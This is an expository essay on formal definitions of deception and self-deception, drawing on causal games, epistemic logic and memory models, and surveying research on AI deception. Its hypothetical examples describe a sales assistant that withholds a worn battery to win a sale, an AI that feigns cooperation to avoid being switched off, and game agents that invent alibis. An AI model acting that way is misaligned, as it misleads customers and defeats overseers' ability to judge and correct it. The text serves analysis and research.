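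Two other examples show what the definition excludes and the two ways in which M fails. In the first, a submarine crew honestly signals the position of a minefield to another submarine, but noise garbles the message and the second crew forms a false belief. M fails because the first crew did not intend this. In the second, a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99 per cent of the time mistakenly calls it in, and the player believes the call. The umpire intended the player to accept the call, but M fails because the umpire, like the assistant with the faulty sensor, did not believe the statement was false.

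Because the definition infers beliefs from behaviour, it has an odd result for the strong signaller. The signaller can see that it is strong, but it would defend either way, so under the definition it does not believe that it is strong. Similarly, an assistant that says "sound" about every battery does not believe that any of them is sound, even when it has a correct reading and the battery is good. Ward and colleagues accept that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends. The definition does at least count the assistant's indifference against it, because deception requires only that the signaller does not believe the statement, as in the looser version of Carson's definition.

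The earlier *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) models deception without beliefs or intentions. In one example, an AI system is equally likely to share its human overseer's aims or to oppose them. It gains 1 point for acting in line with its own aims and loses 1 for acting against them. It also gains 10 points if the overseer leaves it running and loses 10 if the overseer switches it off. A system that opposes the overseer gets −1 + 10 = 9 points if it helps and is left running, and 1 − 10 = −9 if it refuses and is switched off. It therefore helps, as a friendly system would, and the overseer cannot tell the two kinds of system apart.

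On this account, the system has an incentive to deceive the overseer if it has an incentive to influence the overseer's decision, it would lose that incentive if the overseer could see its aims, and the overseer would have decided differently after seeing them. This account is easier to apply, but it also covers an AI system that misleads a person as a side effect of trying to make accurate predictions. It therefore cannot distinguish deliberate deception from some unintended misleading.

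### One message, two payoff tables

The 2023 definition of intention inherits a weakness from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's work. It implies that an agent intends the best possible outcome of whatever it influences. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a counterexample in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. A program recommends videos and scores points while the user keeps watching. Its best result comes when the user happens to fall asleep with the app running, which the program cannot cause. Under the 2023 definition, the program intends this outcome and does not intend the ordinary viewing that its recommendations produce.

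Under the new definition, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed under it. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still burn it down if only the loss of the car were certain, so he intends only to get the money.

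The same test can separate deception from a side effect even when the message and the result are identical. Suppose the assistant sends every buyer a short report that leaves out the battery. Nine in ten batteries are sound, so buyers who receive the short report reasonably pay the full price. In this case the battery is worn out, and a full report would have put the buyer off. The assistant loses 1 point for leaving out a fault, because such omissions lead to complaints. One dealer gives the assistant 5 points for a sale. Another gives it nothing for a sale, but 3 points for a report that fits on a phone screen.

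| The assistant gets | Short report, she buys | Full report, she declines | Full report, but she buys anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points for a sale | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 points for fitting the screen | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both assistants send the short report, since 4 and 2 are both better than 0. The last column shows what a full report would earn if the sale were certain. In that case the first assistant would switch to the full report, because 5 is more than 4. This means it left out the battery in order to make the sale, and so deceived the buyer. The second assistant would still send the short report, because 2 is more than 0, so it misled her as a side effect.

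An assistant can also have mixed motives. Suppose a third dealer gives points for both the sale and the fit, so that the short report earns 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. If only the sale were certain, a full report would earn 5, and if only the fit were certain, it would earn 3. Both are less than 7, so neither guarantee alone would make the assistant switch to the full report. If both were certain, the full report would earn 8, and the assistant would switch. Ward and colleagues let several outcomes be intended together, provided that no smaller group of them would be enough to change the assistant's choice. The third assistant therefore intends both the sale and the fit.

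This verdict can hold even though the third assistant would have sent the short report if sales had earned it nothing, because an agent can have two reasons for an action when one would have been enough. A seller who leaves out the battery both to save space and to fool buyers has still tried to fool them. If we considered only whether the assistant would have made the same cut anyway, the buyer's error would look like a side effect.

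These calculations concern the buyer's decision to buy. A seller who offers a discount to a buyer who has misread the battery display also intends her to buy, and meets the 2023 conditions for deception, although the discount does not mislead her. The definition could be repaired by giving her belief about the battery its own node in the diagram and requiring the seller to intend her to hold it. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram contains a path from its decision, through that outcome, to its payoff. The short report changes her belief about the battery, and that belief leads to the sale. The discount leads to the sale without changing her belief, so the seller who offers it cannot have intended her to hold that belief. The drawback is that nobody can observe the added node directly.

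### Trying the test on trained systems

To apply the test to a trained system, researchers guarantee an outcome in advance and see whether the system's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that learned to play CoinRun, a video game where the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the end of the level. A program that had trained with coins in many places changed its route to collect them. So the first program did not intend to get the coin, even though training had rewarded it for doing so.

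In the same way, an assistant that training has rewarded for sales may have learned only to say "sound", without intending to sell cars.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it a situation, recorded its answer, then changed the prompt so that some outcome was already secure:

- A user thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin, with a warning about allergies. This is some evidence that its first answer was meant to get him to seek help.
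- Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". Asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it simply agreed. If the user suggested an apple, it went on hinting.
- They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It hinted at monkeys first and moved on to bananas once the user had said the word. Saying "monkey" was therefore an intended means, in the same way that a buyer's false belief can be a means to a sale.

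The apple is a useful control, since it shows that GPT-4 did not drop its hints just because the user mentioned a fruit. The ambulance example has no such control. The examples are also single exchanges, and a language model can answer the same prompt differently between runs. The evidence would be much stronger if GPT-4 recommended aspirin in 90 of 100 runs with the ambulance and 10 of 100 without it.

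In another exchange, the test gave a doubtful result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, and the new wording may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In either case, the added sentence would have changed more than whether the user already knew how to make the explosive.

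None of these exchanges required GPT-4 to give anyone a false belief, so they tested intention, not deception. One could test the car assistant by telling it that the buyer has already signed a binding contract and checking whether it now mentions the worn battery. As a control, one would tell it something equally striking but irrelevant, such as that she has chosen a red car. Later studies have tested newer models for deception more directly.

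### What the models leave out

The agents in the logic reason perfectly. A speaker who communicates something also communicates everything that follows from it, and a listener who believes something also believes everything it implies. Suppose the assistant sends the buyer three years of accurate charging records, from which anyone could calculate that the battery has 61 per cent of its original capacity. A real buyer would probably not do the calculation, but a buyer in the logic who believed the records would know at once that the battery was worn. The logic therefore cannot represent a seller who hides a fact in a mass of detail, which is a form of what Whaley called masking.

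Sakama and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it to a more expressive logic. Their definitions could probably still work in one, because the clauses for belief, intention and communication would stay the same even if agents sometimes missed a consequence of their beliefs. It would be harder to remove the assumption that agents are aware of their own beliefs and intentions. In this logic, every liar believes that he is lying, which excludes the seller who avoids looking at the battery and does not know whether he is lying, as well as anyone with an unconscious intention to deceive.

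Both approaches also treat belief as all or nothing, so neither can measure how much Patton's five sets of orders confused a German analyst. Ward and colleagues concede that a continuous measure might be more precise.

The main weakness of the causal games is that the answer depends on the diagram. The third assistant, for example, gets points for both sales and short reports. An investigator who did not know about the points for short reports would leave them out of the diagram and test only the sale. The assistant would still send the short report, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that it had not been trying to sell the car.

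The diagram also has to match the agent's own view of the situation. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In a diagram that treats the uncle and the pedestrian as one person, Louis seems to have carried out his intention. In Louis's own diagram they are two people, and he did not intend to hit the pedestrian.

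Ward and colleagues reply by citing Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's result that an agent which adapts well to many different changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its surroundings. An accurate diagram should then be close to the agent's own model. They argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough for this to apply roughly, but say it is unclear how far language models fit the assumption. The reply is reasonable for capable agents in familiar situations, but it does not help an investigator whose own diagram is missing something.

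The target may also have the wrong diagram. *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios* (Fritzen, Forney and colleagues) studies systems that must make decisions while others try to deceive them, and mentions phishing emails that create a false sense of urgency. The reader of such an email is wrong about what will happen if she does nothing. To represent her error, a model needs one diagram for how things work and another for how she thinks they work.

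## Modelling an agent that deceives itself

The formula for deliberate deception has two agents in it, the assistant *a* and the buyer *b*. The obvious way to describe an assistant that deceives itself about the battery is to write *a* in both places:

¬s ∧ E_a(B_a(s)) ∧ B_a(¬s) ∧ I_a(B_a(s))

The battery is not sound. The assistant believes this, but it also intends to believe that the battery is sound and has brought itself to do so. In the usual logic of belief, no agent can satisfy all these conditions.

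### Deriving the contradiction

That logic is KD45, and its name lists its axioms. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) presents it as the belief counterpart of the standard logic of knowledge. For an agent *a* and any sentences p and q:

- K: if *a* believes p, and believes that p implies q, then *a* believes q.
- D: B_a(p) → ¬B_a(¬p). If *a* believes p, it does not also believe the opposite.
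- 4: B_a(p) → B_a(B_a(p)). If *a* believes p, it believes that it believes p.
- 5: ¬B_a(p) → B_a(¬B_a(p)). If *a* does not believe p, it believes that it does not.

An agent's beliefs may be false in this logic, but they have to be consistent, as *Subjective Knowledge and Reasoning about Agents in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains. The contradiction takes five lines:

1. B_a(¬s), from the formula.
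2. E_a(B_a(s)), from the formula.
3. B_a(s), from line 2, because whatever an agent has brought about is the case.
4. ¬B_a(¬s), from line 3 by D.
5. Lines 1 and 4 contradict each other.

This is the static puzzle about self-deception, stated in symbols. It uses neither self-knowledge axiom (4 or 5) and would arise even without the intention clause.

Self-knowledge causes trouble as soon as the agent tries to deceive itself, whether or not it succeeds. Heidenreich discusses a formula for deception that does not require success, but does require the deceiver to believe that the target doesn't already know the truth. If the deceiver is also the target:

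1. B_a(¬s), because the deceiver believes that the battery is not sound.
2. B_a(¬B_a(¬s)), because it believes that its target does not believe this.
3. B_a(B_a(¬s)), from line 1 by 4.
4. ¬B_a(B_a(¬s)), from line 2 by D.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other.

This is close to the dynamic puzzle, since the plan fails because the agent knows what its target knows.

One response is to accept the result. *A static theory of promises* (2008), a formal theory of how agents commit themselves, stipulates that the target of a deception cannot be its source, because an agent cannot intentionally deceive itself. This keeps every axiom, but the model then cannot describe self-deception, such as that of a car owner who keeps blaming the cold for a worn battery.

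### What each repair gives up

We could drop D and let the agent believe both s and ¬s. But in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so by K the agent would believe everything. *Belief, Contradiction and the Logic of Self-Deception* (da Costa and French, 1990) draws on paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply every sentence. Another option is to weaken K, so that an agent can hold two beliefs without combining them. That would suit the man who believes at his check-up, but not in the pub, that alcohol is poison.

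An agent can hold inconsistent beliefs without deceiving itself. Hilpinen, in *Some Remarks on Self-Deception*, gives the example of a lottery. It seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one of them will win. These beliefs cannot all be true, but someone who holds them is not hiding anything from himself.

Hilpinen describes a different kind of self-deceiver, who believes something but also believes that she does not believe it. In the battery case, this is B_a(¬s) ∧ B_a(¬B_a(¬s)), the pair of beliefs that led to the contradiction in the second derivation. To allow it, we have to give up axiom 4. This self-deceiver is wrong about what she believes, whereas Gur and Sackeim's holds two contradictory beliefs about the battery.

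Hilpinen compares the self-deceiver to someone who utters G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining". The sentence may well be true, but nobody can sincerely assert it. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) shows that no agent in KD45 can believe it either. Rieger (2015) argues that introspection matters less here than it seems, because the aim of avoiding false beliefs is enough to explain what is wrong with believing the sentence. Anyone who believed all of it would believe that it was raining, which would make the second half false.

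An agent in KD45 can, however, believe that one of two such sentences is true. For example, it can believe that either the battery is worn out and it doesn't believe so, or the tyres are worn out and it doesn't believe so. So even an agent with perfect introspection can think that it is missing an unwelcome truth, as long as it can't tell which one.

The logician Andrew Jones discussed these mismatches in a 2013 lecture, *The Logic of Self-Deception*, and a 2015 article. He started from Montaigne's remark that some people fool the world about what they believe, while a larger number fool themselves. Someone who fools himself in this way believes that he believes s, but does not believe s: ¬B_a(s) ∧ B_a(B_a(s)). By 5, he also believes that he does not believe s, and D rules out holding both of these beliefs about himself. Jaakko Hintikka analysed Montaigne's remark in his classic work on the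 logic of belief. His logic did not include 5, so it could represent such a person consistently. Even in that logic, the person could not consistently believe this description of himself, which may be why it sounds incoherent.

Jones argued that Montaigne's case is one of a small group of "self-deception positions". Hintikka's logic cannot represent the others, and KD45 cannot represent any of them. Jones proposed using the weaker logic KD, which drops axioms 4 and 5.

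KD still includes D, so the formula with *a* in both roles remains contradictory. Jones's approach suits accounts on which self-deceivers are wrong about what they believe, such as Funkhouser and Fernández's account of the biology student Ellen. It doesn't help with a car owner who believes that her battery is sound and knows that she believes it. Dropping axioms 4 and 5 makes self-deception possible, but it also allows every other failure of introspection, including that of a program that keeps no record of its own states, so KD doesn't identify which failures are self-deception.

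The remaining repairs divide the agent or change the formula:

| Repair | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Require the deceiver and the target to differ | No axiom, but self-deception becomes impossible |
| Allow belief in both s and ¬s | D, and either K or the rule that a contradiction implies everything |
| Allow a belief that the agent thinks it lacks | 4 |
| Allow the agent to think it has a belief that it lacks | 5 |
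| Assign the two beliefs to different modules | D for the agent as a whole, but not for any module |
| Assign the two beliefs to different times | No axiom, but the agent must forget |
| Remove the true belief and the intention | No axiom, but the self-deception is no longer deliberate |

### An agent made of modules

Suppose the assistant has a diagnostic module *d*, which reads the sensors, and a sales module *v*, which talks to buyers and knows only what *d* passes on. The formula becomes:

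¬s ∧ E_d(B_v(s)) ∧ B_d(¬s) ∧ I_d(B_v(s))

This is consistent because it is the formula for deceiving someone else with the variables renamed. It corresponds to Davidson's and Pears's accounts of a divided mind and faces the same objection, that it describes one thing deceiving another within the same agent rather than an agent deceiving itself.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even those who think self-deception is intentional tend to agree that an account of it should use only what Talbott calls "innocent" divisions of the mind, which we already need to explain other behaviour. Whether a division is innocent is easier to check in software than in people. If the engineers separated the diagnosis module from the sales module so that diagnosis could run while the sales module was offline, the division is innocent. There is also some reason to treat the modules as one agent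 if they serve the same goal and a single planner uses both.

A simpler explanation than self-deception may still be enough. If the link between the modules is slow and *d* sends only every tenth reading, *v* will often be wrong, but it will underestimate the battery's condition about as often as it overestimates it. The case for self-deception is stronger if *d* withholds mainly bad readings, and stronger still if *d* stops withholding them when *v* is certain to believe the battery is sound anyway. That would indicate that *d* withholds them in order to produce the belief.

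### An agent that edits its own memory

Deceiver and target can also be the same agent at different times. Suppose the assistant finds at night (time 0) that the battery is worn out, deletes the bad readings, and in the morning (time 1) consults its log and concludes that the battery is sound:

¬s ∧ E_a0(B_a1(s)) ∧ B_a0(¬s) ∧ I_a0(B_a1(s))

This is how Ike the prankster deceived himself with his diary. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an official who destroys the records of his crimes and forges others, expecting to have forgotten all this by the time anyone investigates. Such plans rely on what the philosopher Mark Johnston calls "autonomous means", processes like ordinary forgetting that need no further supervision.

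But an assistant that knows it keeps bad entries out of its log should not trust a log that has none. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) includes this suspicion in an economic model that treats memory as a game between a person's earlier and later selves.

The earlier self has a reason to mislead the later one because people give too much weight to the present. A student may want on Monday to study on Friday, but when Friday comes the effort looms larger and she gives up too easily. If she is more confident of passing, she is more likely to study. The game has four steps:

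1. The earlier self receives bad news about her ability with probability 1 − q. Otherwise she hears nothing, which counts as good news.
2. If the news is bad, she chooses the probability λ that she will remember it. She cannot invent a memory.
3. If the later self remembers no bad news, she works out how likely it is that there was none. This probability is r = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)).
4. She uses r to estimate her chance of success and decides whether to make the effort.

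In equilibrium, λ is the earlier self's best choice given how much the later self trusts her memory, and that level of trust is correct given λ. People can choose λ without being able to delete memories, for example by dwelling on praise, avoiding reminders of failure, or looking for reasons why a critic has poor taste.

Suppose passing an exam is worth 100 points to the student. If she studies, her chance of passing is 80 per cent after good news and 40 per cent after bad news, and good and bad news are equally likely. The effort of studying takes away between 0 and 100 points, with every value equally likely, and she learns the amount only on Friday. On Friday she values the future benefit of passing at only 70 per cent of its Monday value.

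After bad news, passing is worth 40 points on average, so on Monday she wants to study if the cost turns out to be below 40. On Friday she will study only if it is below 0.7 × 40 = 28. If she forgets the news and trusts her memory completely, she will think her chance is 80 per cent and study at any cost below 56. She gains when the cost is between 28 and 40, because she no longer gives up too easily, but loses when it is between 40 and 56, because she is overconfident. The average gain is 12²/200 = 0.72 points and the average loss is 16²/200 = 1.28, so she is better off remembering.

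Now suppose that she always forgets bad news and knows that she does. She then learns nothing from remembering no bad news, so r = 0.5 and she estimates her chance at 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 per cent. She studies at any cost below 0.7 × 60 = 42. The gain is still 0.72, but the loss from overconfidence is only 2²/200 = 0.02, so forgetting now leaves her better off.

| How often she remembers bad news | r | Estimated chance with no bad memory | Studies if the cost is below | Value of forgetting bad news |
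|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 80% | 56 | −0.56 |
| Five times in six | 6/7 | 74% | 52 | 0 |
| Never | 1/2 | 60% | 42 | +0.70 |

Each row is an equilibrium, so the same student could be honest with herself or in permanent denial. Bénabou and Tirole find three equilibria like these when people's bias towards the present is moderate and forgetting takes no effort. Denial is the only equilibrium when the bias is strong enough, and honesty is the only one when it is weak enough.

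The later self's distrust also makes her underestimate her chance after good news. If the student always forgets bad news, she will put her chance at 60 per cent even when it is 80. She then won't study when the effort required is between 42 and 56, which loses her 4.34 points on average. Since good and bad news are equally likely, the habit lowers her average result by (4.34 − 0.70)/2 = 1.82 points. She would do better never to forget, but once she distrusts her memory, she still gains by forgetting each piece of bad news.

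This student may not be deceiving herself. If she always forgets bad news, her estimate of 60 per cent is right given what she remembers, so she is ignorant of the news rather than mistaken. If she forgets it one time in six, a lapse leaves her 74 per cent confident when her real chance is 40 per cent, which is more like deception. Either way, she can suspect that she has forgotten something unwelcome without knowing what it was, much like the agent that thinks either its battery or its tyres are worn out.

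Darwin made it a rule to write down at once any fact that went against his results, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

Bénabou and Tirole also consider people who discount their memories too little. If the student always forgets bad news but allows for only half of her forgetting, r rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3, and she estimates her chance at 67 per cent, 7 points above the true average of 60. When people discount fully, their errors cancel out on average, but most people can still be too optimistic. For example, if only a quarter of students had good news and the rest forgot their bad news, everyone would estimate 50 per cent, which is 10 points too high for three-quarters of them and 30 points too low for the other quarter.

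When a program loses records, a full disk is a simpler explanation than self-deception. An assistant that overwrites its oldest readings loses good and bad ones at the same rate. It would be evidence of a motive if the assistant kept, for example, 80 per cent of the good readings but only 30 per cent of equally old bad ones, and the gap closed when bad readings no longer put a sale at risk.

For people, a rival explanation is that evolution has simply made them optimistic. Bénabou and Tirole object that confidence varies between tasks and over time, that many people underrate themselves, and that people often work hard to defend their self-image. This is a good argument against a constant bias, but a weaker one against an inherited bias that appears only when something threatens a person's self-image.

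### Hope as its own reward

In Bénabou and Tirole's main model, confidence is valuable because it leads to effort. Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker's article "Optimal Expectations" (2005) assumes that people enjoy looking forward to good things, so a hopeful belief is worth something even if it changes nothing. The best belief balances this pleasure against the worse decisions it causes.

A hypothetical student has a 40 per cent chance of passing and no problem with willpower. Each percentage point she adds to her estimate gives her 0.1 units of pleasure while she waits. If she overestimates her chance by x percentage points, she will sometimes study when it is not worth the effort, which loses her x²/200 units on average. Overestimating by one point gains her 0.1 units and loses her only 0.005. She does best at 10 points, where she gains 1 unit and loses 0.5. At 20 points, the gain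 and the loss are equal.

This result explains why a little optimism could be common, since the first small errors do almost no harm. But the student fully trusts her hopeful estimate. If she discounted it, as Bénabou and Tirole's student does, she would lose much of the pleasure it gives her.

The two models also make different predictions. A patient waiting for a test result can do nothing to change it, so confidence has no effect on effort, and Bénabou and Tirole's main model does not predict optimism. Brunnermeier and Parker's model does, because hope is still pleasant. Some people play down their past successes so that they won't be tempted to slack off. Bénabou and Tirole can explain this as a way to keep up effort, whereas the pleasure of hope would make these people more optimistic.

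Brunnermeier and Parker's model fits motivationalist accounts of self-deception, which say that desire biases belief without any plan. Its trade-off resembles the downsides of being wrong that Mele uses to explain why Josh demands strong evidence against his favourite chocolate. But even if a certain amount of hope would be best for a person, it doesn't follow that anyone chose it, or that her mind has a way of reaching it.

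### An agent with biased updating

A program can also reach a welcome belief directly, by giving unwelcome evidence too little weight, as the assistant does when it discounts unfavourable battery readings.

Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that the battery is sound. A favourable reading should multiply those odds by 3, and an unfavourable one should divide them by 3. After three favourable and five unfavourable readings, the odds should be 3³/3⁵, or 1 to 9, a 10 per cent chance. But the assistant gives each unfavourable reading only a fifth of its proper weight, so the five count as one. Its odds are 3³/3¹, or 9 to 1, and it concludes that the battery is 90 per cent likely to be sound.

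If we count 90 per cent as belief, its state is:

¬s ∧ E_a(B_a(s)) ∧ ¬B_a(¬s)

This contains no contradiction, because the assistant never believed that the battery was worn out and had no intention of misleading itself. It is the design closest to Mele's account. When the assistant reports its estimate to the buyer, the formula is:

¬s ∧ C_ab(s) ∧ E_a(B_b(s)) ∧ I_a(B_b(s)) ∧ B_a(s)

The same formula describes the assistant with the faulty sensor. The two assistants differ in why they came to believe s, but the notation records only what each agent believes and intends.

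According to Hilpinen, in ordinary cases a self-deceiver would not hold the belief if he had treated the evidence fairly, and would have treated it fairly if he had not preferred the belief to be true. This does not fit a jealous husband who believes what he fears, so Hilpinen also gives a more general condition, that the belief depends on how desirable its truth would be. For a program, we can replace desirability with what the program gains or loses, then change the gains and see whether its belief changes.

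### Self-deception or a bad estimate

A program is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the results. For example, about 90 of every 100 batteries it rates 90 per cent likely to be sound are sound. Poor calibration does not prove self-deception, since a program can be overconfident about everything, and a program can deceive itself and still be well calibrated. If students always forgot bad news but fully allowed for their forgetting, they would all estimate their chance of passing at 60 per cent, and if they all studied, 60 per cent would pass.

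Varying the evidence and the payoffs separately is more informative. In the table below, the overconfident program counts every reading twice. The program with skewed data was trained mostly on good batteries, so it starts with odds of 81 to 1 that a battery is sound, but it weighs the readings correctly. Of the last two programs, one always gives unfavourable readings a fifth of their proper weight, and the other does this to whichever readings would cost it money. Each cell gives the program's estimate of the probability that the battery is sound.

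| Program | 3 favourable, 5 unfavourable | 6 favourable, 10 unfavourable | 3 favourable, 5 unfavourable, but a worn battery pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10% | 1.2% | 10% |
| Overconfident | 1.2% | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| Trained on skewed data | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Always discounts unfavourable readings | 90% | 98.8% | 90% |
| Discounts whatever costs it money | 90% | 98.8% | 0.8% |

The last three programs give the same answer on the original readings. Doubling the evidence distinguishes the program trained on skewed data, because enough good evidence eventually outweighs a bad starting point. The other two become more confident in their answer as the evidence against it grows. Rewarding worn batteries then distinguishes these two, because only the program that follows its rewards changes its estimate.

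Payoffs can be evidence, so the payoff test needs some precautions. In one of Hilpinen's examples, Senator Bob Graham was confident in 2001 that the United States would catch Osama bin Laden because it was too important to fail. This could have been wishful thinking, or he could have meant that the importance of the goal would keep the search going. Similarly, if dealers offer large commissions only on well-maintained cars, a program should raise its estimate when the commission is large. The tester therefore has to assign payoffs at random, tell the program that they are random, and keep the readings the same.

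The tester should also ask for a probability rather than a verdict. If missing a fault carries a heavy penalty, a program may reasonably report that a battery is worn out even when its estimate of the chance is only 15 per cent.

A change in the reported probability could also be a lie. To check, the tester can give the program a task that it would do badly if its estimate were wrong, such as planning a delivery with the same car. If it reports to buyers that the battery is 90 per cent likely to be sound but plans extra charging stops, it probably has the correct estimate somewhere. It may then be lying, or one module may be withholding the estimate from another. If it plans no extra stops and the car runs out of charge, it seems to have believed its own report.

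If the program explains its estimates, its explanations are further evidence of whether it is deceiving itself. Hilpinen compares self-deceivers to scientists who protect a failing theory by adding new assumptions, none of which leads to a successful prediction. A program that attributes short range to the cold should expect the range to recover in spring. If it doesn't, an honest but mistaken program should become less confident, whereas a self-deceiving one tends to find a new excuse. Some self-deceivers never form a false belief. Hilpinen imagines a husband who refuses to form any opinion about his wife's affair despite overwhelming evidence, and a program could likewise call its results "inconclusive" after fifty bad readings.

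The assistant in the battery case, which always discounts unfavourable readings, is the hardest program to classify. It has no motive that responds to its present payoffs, so on its own it is just biased. But it acquired the bias because training rewarded favourable estimates. If engineers retrained it with rewards for finding worn batteries, the bias would probably reverse. As with Kenton and colleagues' thermostat, the program and its training together respond to a change that the finished program would ignore.

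*A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* proposes a single account of animal deception, deception between people and self-deception, based on function instead of intention. On such a view, the assistant's history could be enough to make it a self-deceiver, if training preserved the bias because it misled. It seems clearer to say that training produced a motivated bias in a program that has no motive of its own.

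## Which category a language model's misleading output belongs to

AI researchers have used Whaley's classification of deception methods more than his division between deliberate and unintended misleading. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), a paper on agents that keep their goals private, takes the methods of hiding and showing from Bell and Whaley. It also says that computer science had to widen the definition of deception to include machines that have no beliefs. If a machine has no beliefs or intentions, only its methods can be classified.

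*Characterising Deception in AI* (Masters, Smith and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field and offers five categories: imitating, obfuscating, tricking, calculating and reframing. For example, a chatbot that passes for a person is imitating, and a program that works out when bluffing is worthwhile is calculating. The categories describe how a system misleads people and don't depend on whether it intends to.

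*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies Whaley's six methods to AI agents that play Among Us, a game in which two "imposters" secretly kill six "crewmates", who try to identify them. The agents move around a three-dimensional world and argue in meetings. Two of the researchers read the logs of 48 games, identified 23 kinds of deceptive behaviour and labelled each with one of Whaley's methods. An imposter that wanders about like an ordinary crewmate is masking, one that pretends to work on a task is repackaging, and one that makes up an alibi is inventing.

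Nine of the 23 behaviours have a label for hiding and 14 have one for showing. None has both, although Whaley held that every deception hides something and shows something. All eight kinds of outright false statement count as inventing, so the labels do little to distinguish one lie from another. Human annotators agreed well on which behaviours occurred (Cohen's kappa = 0.79). But each behaviour comes with a fixed Whaley label, so this agreement does not show that independent judges would give a behaviour the same label.

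Ahn and colleagues do not use Whaley's upper division either. They label only what imposters do, and the rules of the game give every imposter a reason to deceive. A crewmate that misremembers where it was would also mislead the others, but the scheme has no label for that. The taxonomy in Tekkesinoglu's *When Explanations Deceive* (2026) does divide by intent. It covers the explanations AI systems give for their decisions, and its unintentional category includes those that mislead because of the limits of the method that produced them.

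### Definitions that leave out intention

Peter Park and colleagues' 2024 survey, *AI Deception*, defines deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" to achieve some outcome other than the truth. This definition can be applied without knowing what a system intends. It covers a program that bluffs at poker, a chatbot that flatters its users and an assistant that says "sound" because training rewarded the word. The differences between these systems may not matter for estimating the harm they do, but an engineer needs to know them to fix the systems. Better ratings might stop the flattery, but they would not remove a goal that deception serves.

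The 2025 survey with the same main title, *AI Deception*, also leaves out intention, but its formal definition requires the listener's belief to differ from the system's. Anyone applying it must therefore still establish what the system believes. If an assistant with a faulty sensor tells a buyer "sound" and she believes it, the two share the same belief, so under this definition the assistant has not deceived her.

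The 2025 survey distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a model produces nonsense or contradicts its source material, on the ground that a hallucinating model gains nothing from the listener's response. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. If raters reward confident answers during training, inventing a citation may have increased the model's reward then, even though it gains nothing from the response of someone who reads the citation later.

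### A scale from behavioural to strategic

*From Hallucination to Scheming*, by Jerick Shi and colleagues, adopts Park's definition but adds a scale for how far a goal explains the misleading output. Suppose a model gives a user the false claim that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts and be generating a plausible sentence. It may have access to the negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have the objective of keeping the user engaged, which is easier if she thinks well of the supplement.

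Shi and colleagues call the first two explanations behavioural deception and the last one strategic deception. They call an output strategic only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the listener as a way to advance it, and chose the output for that reason. Strategic deception is close to Whaley's deliberate deception. Behavioural deception is roughly unintended misleading, and some of it is also functional deception.

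The scale has the advantage of allowing for a weak goal that only partly influences what a model writes, whereas Whaley's categories don't allow for degrees. But the scale leaves out self-deception. Shi and colleagues treat a model's false account of its own reasoning as misleading to the reader, and don't ask whether the model is also mistaken about that reasoning.

Their rule that only strategic deception can involve false commitments also seems too strict. A chatbot may write "I'll remind you tomorrow" when it has no way to send a reminder, simply because people often write this. The user then has a false belief about what the chatbot will do, even though the chatbot didn't write the sentence to achieve a goal.

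Shi and colleagues classified 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, under their scheme and found that 58 per cent concern behavioural deception. All 50 test whether models make things up, but only nine test whether they leave things out, and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading. A model that misled people with true statements, as Mary did when she told John about Valentino's illness, could pass nearly all of them.

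### Whether the misleading effect explains the output

Yakov Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (September 2026) begins with a machine that tosses two coins. One coin decides whether the machine writes that it will trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it writes that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it writes that it will trade and won't admit it. Judged by its output alone, the machine would count as deceitful in those cases, although nothing in it favours misleading anyone.

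Shkolnikov warns against four inferences of this kind:

- from a model's later report to an earlier choice or belief;
- from a false output to a preference for that output;
- from a preference for a falsehood to a preference for misleading someone;
- from a deceptive strategy to one that the model developed by itself.

Shkolnikov tested two models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one experiment, the models had to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "done". When Shkolnikov later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. The text up to that point was the same in every run, so each model's internal state was the same too. The models were not lying, because they had made no choice to report. When the text specified a secret choice, they reported it correctly in all 160 cases.

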